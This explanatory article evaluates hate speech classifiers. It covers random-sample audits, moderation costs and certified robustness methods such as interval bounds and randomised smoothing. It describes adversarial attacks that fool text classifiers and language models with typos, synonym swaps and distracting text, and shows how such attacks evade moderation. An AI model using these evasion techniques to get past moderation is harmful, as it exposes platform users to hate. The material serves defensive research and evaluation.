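A classifier with a precision of 11% can still save people work, though it shouldn't delete posts automatically. When the classifiers in the 2026 audit ranked all tweets by score, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. At a prevalence of 0.29%, someone reading that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with about one in 345 when reading tweets at random.

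In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues concluded that moderating a high share of hate requires a lot of human review. The 2026 audit simulated this review and estimated its cost. It assumed that three moderators read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour each, which works out to about 267 fully reviewed tweets per moderator in an eight-hour day. The simulation ranked tweets for review by their hate score multiplied by a measure of how many likes, replies and reposts they had received in the first ten minutes.

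At the company's reported 2023 staffing level, this would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement would have cost 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets, regardless of engagement, would have cost 16.6% of revenue.

These costs may be too high, since many platforms assign a single moderator to each post. The simulation also assumes moderators reach the right verdict and act in time. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.93 on HateCheck), so real moderators would presumably miss some hate and remove some harmless posts.

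### What a random sample can certify

A random sample supports a claim that a suite can't, namely an error rate for a whole stated range of posts, with a known margin of uncertainty. Suppose a classifier catches 45 of the 58 hateful English tweets in the 2026 audit and flags 1,500 of the other 29,942. The Wilson method, which remains reliable for small counts and rates near zero, gives these intervals:

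| | In the sample | 95% interval for all English tweets that day |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful accuracy | 78% | 65% to 86% |
| Non-hateful accuracy | 95.0% | 94.7% to 95.2% |
| Prevalence | 0.19% | 0.15% to 0.25% |

A performance estimate from a random sample of real posts covers jokes, slang, misspellings and topics that no test writer thought of, because every post had the same chance of being drawn. The estimate is valid even if the classifier treats similar texts differently.

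Researchers can also use random samples to check what a platform reports about itself. Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2021 presented hate speech as one of the categories the company acted on most, but a count of removals doesn't measure how much hate the platform missed. In the 2026 audit, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone five months later, including tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets.

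These figures measure the whole moderation process, including user reports, staff decisions and inaction. They aren't the error rate of Twitter's classifier, which may have flagged many tweets that nobody removed.

### What a random sample misses

The interval for hateful accuracy in the example is 21 percentage points wide because only 58 of the 30,000 tweets the annotators read were hateful. Even if the classifier had caught all 58, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate would still be 5%. To find the 299 hateful tweets needed to support an error rate below 1%, the annotators would have had to label about 155,000 English tweets.

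The random sample has too few examples of rarer kinds of hate to test a classifier on them. Only one of the 58 English tweets was violent, so the sample can't show whether a classifier catches threats, which F5 tests with 133 cases. It also can't show how well a classifier handles hateful negations or reclaimed slurs. A classifier could get every reclaimed slur wrong, and its accuracy on non-hateful posts in a random sample might fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

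A random sample of posts also differs from a random sample of what people read. Two thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit had no likes, replies or reposts after ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. A classifier that missed only those popular tweets would catch 89% of the hateful tweets but fail to prevent most of the exposure. Tonneau and colleagues therefore drew a second sample in which tweets with more engagement were more likely to be selected.

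Gold labels also limit these results, because an error rate from a random sample measures disagreement with the annotators' majority, and real posts are harder to label than HateCheck's sentences. For the audit, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. This would catch harmless tweets mislabelled as hateful, but hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed would stay labelled as harmless.

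The interval accounts only for random sampling error within one day. It doesn't account for differences between that day and others, when people might be posting about an election or a war, or using insults that didn't exist in 2022. Twitter also changed owners about a month after the sampled day, and the new leadership cut moderation staff and relaxed the rules. A platform that wants to know its error rate this year needs to draw and label a new sample.

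## What a mathematical proof of robustness covers

A random sample can bound how often a classifier is wrong, but it can't show that the classifier is right about every text in a range. If the range is small enough, someone can find out by testing every text in it.

A post of 20 characters allows at most 19 swaps of two adjacent characters. If the classifier gives every resulting version the same label as the original, that proves that no single swap of this kind changes this post's label. It proves nothing about other posts, or about two swaps in a row, which allow up to 361 sequences. It also doesn't prove that the label is right for every version, since a swap can change the meaning, as when "united" becomes "untied".

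### Trying every typo

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested typos exhaustively on sentences from film reviews. Each letter could change into one neighbouring letter on the keyboard, with up to three typos per sentence. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in total. The largest total for any sentence in the test set was over 1.4 million.

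The researchers trained a small neural network in four ways to classify the sentences as positive or negative. They then measured its accuracy under attack by HotFlip, a program that searches for harmful typos, and compared that with the share of sentences it classified correctly in every version.

| Training | No typos | HotFlip's typos | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
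| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

An attack program such as HotFlip gives the same kind of evidence as a test suite. The network trained on HotFlip's typos seemed almost immune to typos that HotFlip chose, but two thirds of that apparent robustness disappeared under exhaustive testing. For example, HotFlip missed the typo "sern" for "seen", which changed a label from negative to positive.

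### Bounding every combination at once

Testing every possible input soon becomes impossible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered film reviews in which an attacker may replace every word with a similar one. They allowed at most eight substitutes per word and used a language model to exclude those that made the sentence implausible, but the median review still had 10³¹ possible versions.

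Interval bounds, the method behind the last row of the table above, cover all the versions without running the classifier on each. Suppose a very simple classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights up and labels a text hateful if the total is above 0. A three-word text has these ranges of weights across the allowed substitutes:

| Word | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.5 |
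| Second | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The lowest possible total is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the classifier labels every combination hateful. With eight substitutes per word, the text would have 9³ = 729 versions, but finding the lowest total would require only the 27 weights.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and transforms these numbers in several layers. For each number in the list, Jia and colleagues took the lowest and highest value among the word's allowed substitutes. They then calculated how low and high each value in the next layer could go, and repeated this for each layer up to the final score. If even the worst possible score gives the correct label, the classifier is certified for that review, which means no combination of the allowed substitutes can make it wrong.

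The bounds are often too wide because the calculation leaves out how values in the network depend on each other. Suppose one value lies between 1 and 2, and the network calculates another as 3 minus the first. The second value also lies between 1 and 2, so adding the ranges gives a sum between 2 and 4, although the actual sum is always 3. If the check requires a sum of at least 2.5, it fails even though every input meets that requirement. A passed check is therefore proof, but a failed one is inconclusive, unlike in HateCheck, where a failure demonstrates a real error and a pass is inconclusive.

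Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training networks to improve the worst-case bound as well as to classify ordinary reviews. The table shows their results for a small convolutional network, which processes text in short windows of words. They tested attacks and certificates on 1,000 randomly chosen reviews.

| Training | Original reviews | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
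| With random substitutions | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

(The proceedings abstract by Jia and colleagues gives somewhat higher figures under attack, 12% for ordinary training and 41% for random substitutions.)

The last two columns bound the share of reviews that a network classifies correctly in every allowed version. The attack found an error on every review not counted in its column, and the certificates rule out errors on every review counted in theirs. For the network trained with interval bounds, the true share is between 74.2% and 75.0%. The certificates are useless for the ordinary network, but the attack shows that it was badly vulnerable. In one review, changing "found" to "discovered" in a remark about finding a worse film changed the predicted label from negative to positive.

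Obtaining the guarantee lowered accuracy on the original reviews by eight percentage points. Giving similar words identical numbers would also make swapping them harmless, but the classifier could then not distinguish "excellent" from "terrible". Jia and colleagues found that grouping each word with its similar words, and those with theirs, would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that includes both.

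Interval bounds also work badly on deep networks because each layer makes them looser. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result on BERT.

### Voting over random variants

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many random variants of a text, runs the classifier on each and takes a vote. Suppose a text has 20 words and each variant shows the classifier only five of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, 75% of the variants hide it. Those variants are the same before and after the attack, so at most 25% of the votes can change.

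| Words changed | Variants that hide all of them | Votes that could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 60.1% |

If the vote was unanimous, changing two words can't overturn the majority, but changing three might. Hiding more words would extend the guarantee but leave the classifier even less text to judge by.

In practice, people estimate the vote from a random sample of the 15,504 possible variants, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. It also covers only the voting procedure, so a platform that certifies the vote but then runs the underlying classifier once per post loses the guarantee.

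In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) swapped words at random instead of hiding them. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 91% of film reviews, but only 20.1% when an attacker replaced words with synonyms. With voting, they certified 87.35% of the reviews against every combination of the synonyms on their list. They drew each random replacement from up to 100 related words. When they raised that limit to 1,000 for a smaller network, its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, and its certified accuracy also fell.

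Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. The best method tested in the causal intervention paper reached 76.45% on the same film reviews, which is lower than what Ye and colleagues had reported two years earlier. Presumably the two teams allowed different substitutes or used different settings.

### Certificates for language models

Voting needs only a classifier's outputs, so it also works with commercial language models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied it to GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published and which is now several generations old. They hid words, filled the gaps with similar ones and collected 1,000 variants of each text. The certified range was the number of words an attacker could change without changing the answer, at a confidence level of 95%:

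| Task | Average certified range |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 1.58 words |
| Topic of news items | 3.51 words |
| School maths problems | 1.16 words |

These ranges are small and may still be optimistic. The method first uses a language model to shorten each text to its most important words, and the range measures changes to the shortened text. If an attacker changes one or two words in the original and this affects which words the model keeps, the shortened text could change by more than one or two words. The method also discards variants that differ in meaning from the largest group. The theorem behind the ranges bounds the vote over all variants, and it isn't obvious that the same bound holds after some are discarded.

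The proof also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 variants per post, a platform that gets 100,000 posts would have to run the model 100 million times. Researchers are still developing the approach. *AdaptDel* (2025), for example, makes its variants by random deletion with an adjustable deletion rate.

Nobody seems to have published a certificate for a classifier's results on HateCheck, and recent studies of toxicity classifiers tend to test robustness by attacking the classifier. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), an attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.88% to 0.00%. Switching off two of the classifier's internal components raised its accuracy under attack to 66.00%. But a different defence worked better for a classifier trained on other data, and a stronger attack might lower the 66.00% figure, as exhaustive testing did for the typo-trained network.

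*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) rewords texts and compares a moderation classifier's average output before and after. This comparison can miss even the errors that the rewording causes. If ten posts change from safe to unsafe and ten others change from unsafe to safe, the average stays the same.

### When the label should change

A certificate for a new post guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may still be wrong. A classifier that labels everything non-hateful would earn a certificate with unlimited range on every text. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified texts that the classifier labels correctly, which requires gold labels.

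The 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified also combines proof with sampling. They proved that the network correctly classified every allowed version of about 742 particular reviews. As a measure of how the network would do on other reviews from the same source, 74.2% is a statistical estimate, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

Sometimes a small change to a text should change its label. The theorem in *CluCERT* lets an attacker use any word as a replacement. If a classifier labels "I hate immigrants." hateful and that label is certified against any one-word replacement, the classifier must also label "I love immigrants." hateful, which is an error. HateCheck's contrast cases test for this kind of error.

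Restricting the changes to synonyms removes the contradiction, but training for stability can still make a classifier too stable. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained two language models on a task like SNLI, using the random swaps from *SAFER*. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should not change the label, and with antonyms, which usually should. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

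| Model and training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, random swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, random swaps | 10.0% | 67.2% |

An antonym attack succeeded when the model kept its old answer. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT on both kinds of change. This lowered the success rate of antonym attacks to about 35%, but synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time. Anyone who looked only at resistance to synonym attacks would prefer the random swaps and miss the extra errors.

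### The specification problem

Proving anything about a range of texts requires defining the range precisely enough for a program to use, which is called the specification problem. Such a definition is easy to write for swapped letters and feasible for added spaces or swapped keys, so HateCheck's spelling tests (F25 to F29) are the part of the suite best suited to proof.

Synonyms are already harder, because someone has to judge which substitutions preserve the correct label, and a proof relies on those judgements even when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in "the whole race of human kind". If a synonym list for hate speech detection paired a slur with the group's neutral name, a classifier would have to give an insult and a plain statement the same label to be proved robust.

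Any list of changes also becomes outdated. *ContiGuard* (2026) starts from the premise that people keep finding new ways to disguise toxic text, and tests nine of them. A program could list every variant of some, such as repeated letters or "id10t" for "idiot". Others surround the text with distracting words or authoritative-sounding sentences, and nobody can list every sentence that might distract a classifier. A certificate against word substitutions does not cover these additions.

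One alternative is to define the range by meaning. Language software often represents a whole sentence as a point in a space where similar sentences are supposed to be close together, and a verifier can prove that a classifier gives every point in some region the same label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that most points in a region correspond to no sentence, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover very few real sentences. They add that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain even fewer sentences.

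The regions can also contain sentences that should get a different label. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must recognise when users ask whether it is human. A region built around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" might also include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which a language model had produced as a paraphrase. The second sentence doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human, so if the classifier provably gives both the same label, it is wrong about one of them. Casadio and colleagues reduce both problems by building regions from reworded sentences, and they propose measuring how often such errors occur.

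No one has a formal specification for counter speech, reclaimed slurs or implied meaning. A specification for counter speech would have to distinguish quoting a remark to condemn it from quoting it to spread it, for every possible wording. For reclaimed slurs, the text alone may not be enough to tell whether the use is hateful, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hateful from another. Feng and colleagues noted in 2019 that certification had largely been limited to simple numerical changes, like those used for images, because changes to language are so hard to formalise.

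A verifier can't use even a written definition of hate speech as a specification. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) encodes a user's definition and measures how far a trained model departs from it. It found gaps on six common hate speech datasets. The method can detect departures from the definition, but it can't prove that a model has none.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

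Defenders of certification can reply that even a narrow guarantee rules out a family of failures. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) argues that training on examples of attacks leaves many combinations of changes uncovered, whereas certification bounds the worst case without generating them. Jia and colleagues' certificates cover a median of 10³¹ versions per review. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while their attack took more than three hours on the same reviews and proved less. Jia and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language.

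A proof of robustness can guarantee that no combination of the typos on its list will hide a particular hateful post from the classifier. HateCheck's 173 cases with added spaces can't establish anything comparable. The guarantee matters because people who want to evade moderation choose their disguises deliberately. Even if the classifier has a low error rate on random typos, they can still evade it if a few typos reliably work.

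The value of the guarantee depends on how certified training affects accuracy on ordinary posts. If hateful posts are as rare as they are in HateDay, each percentage point of accuracy lost on non-hateful posts would add more wrong flags than there are hateful posts.
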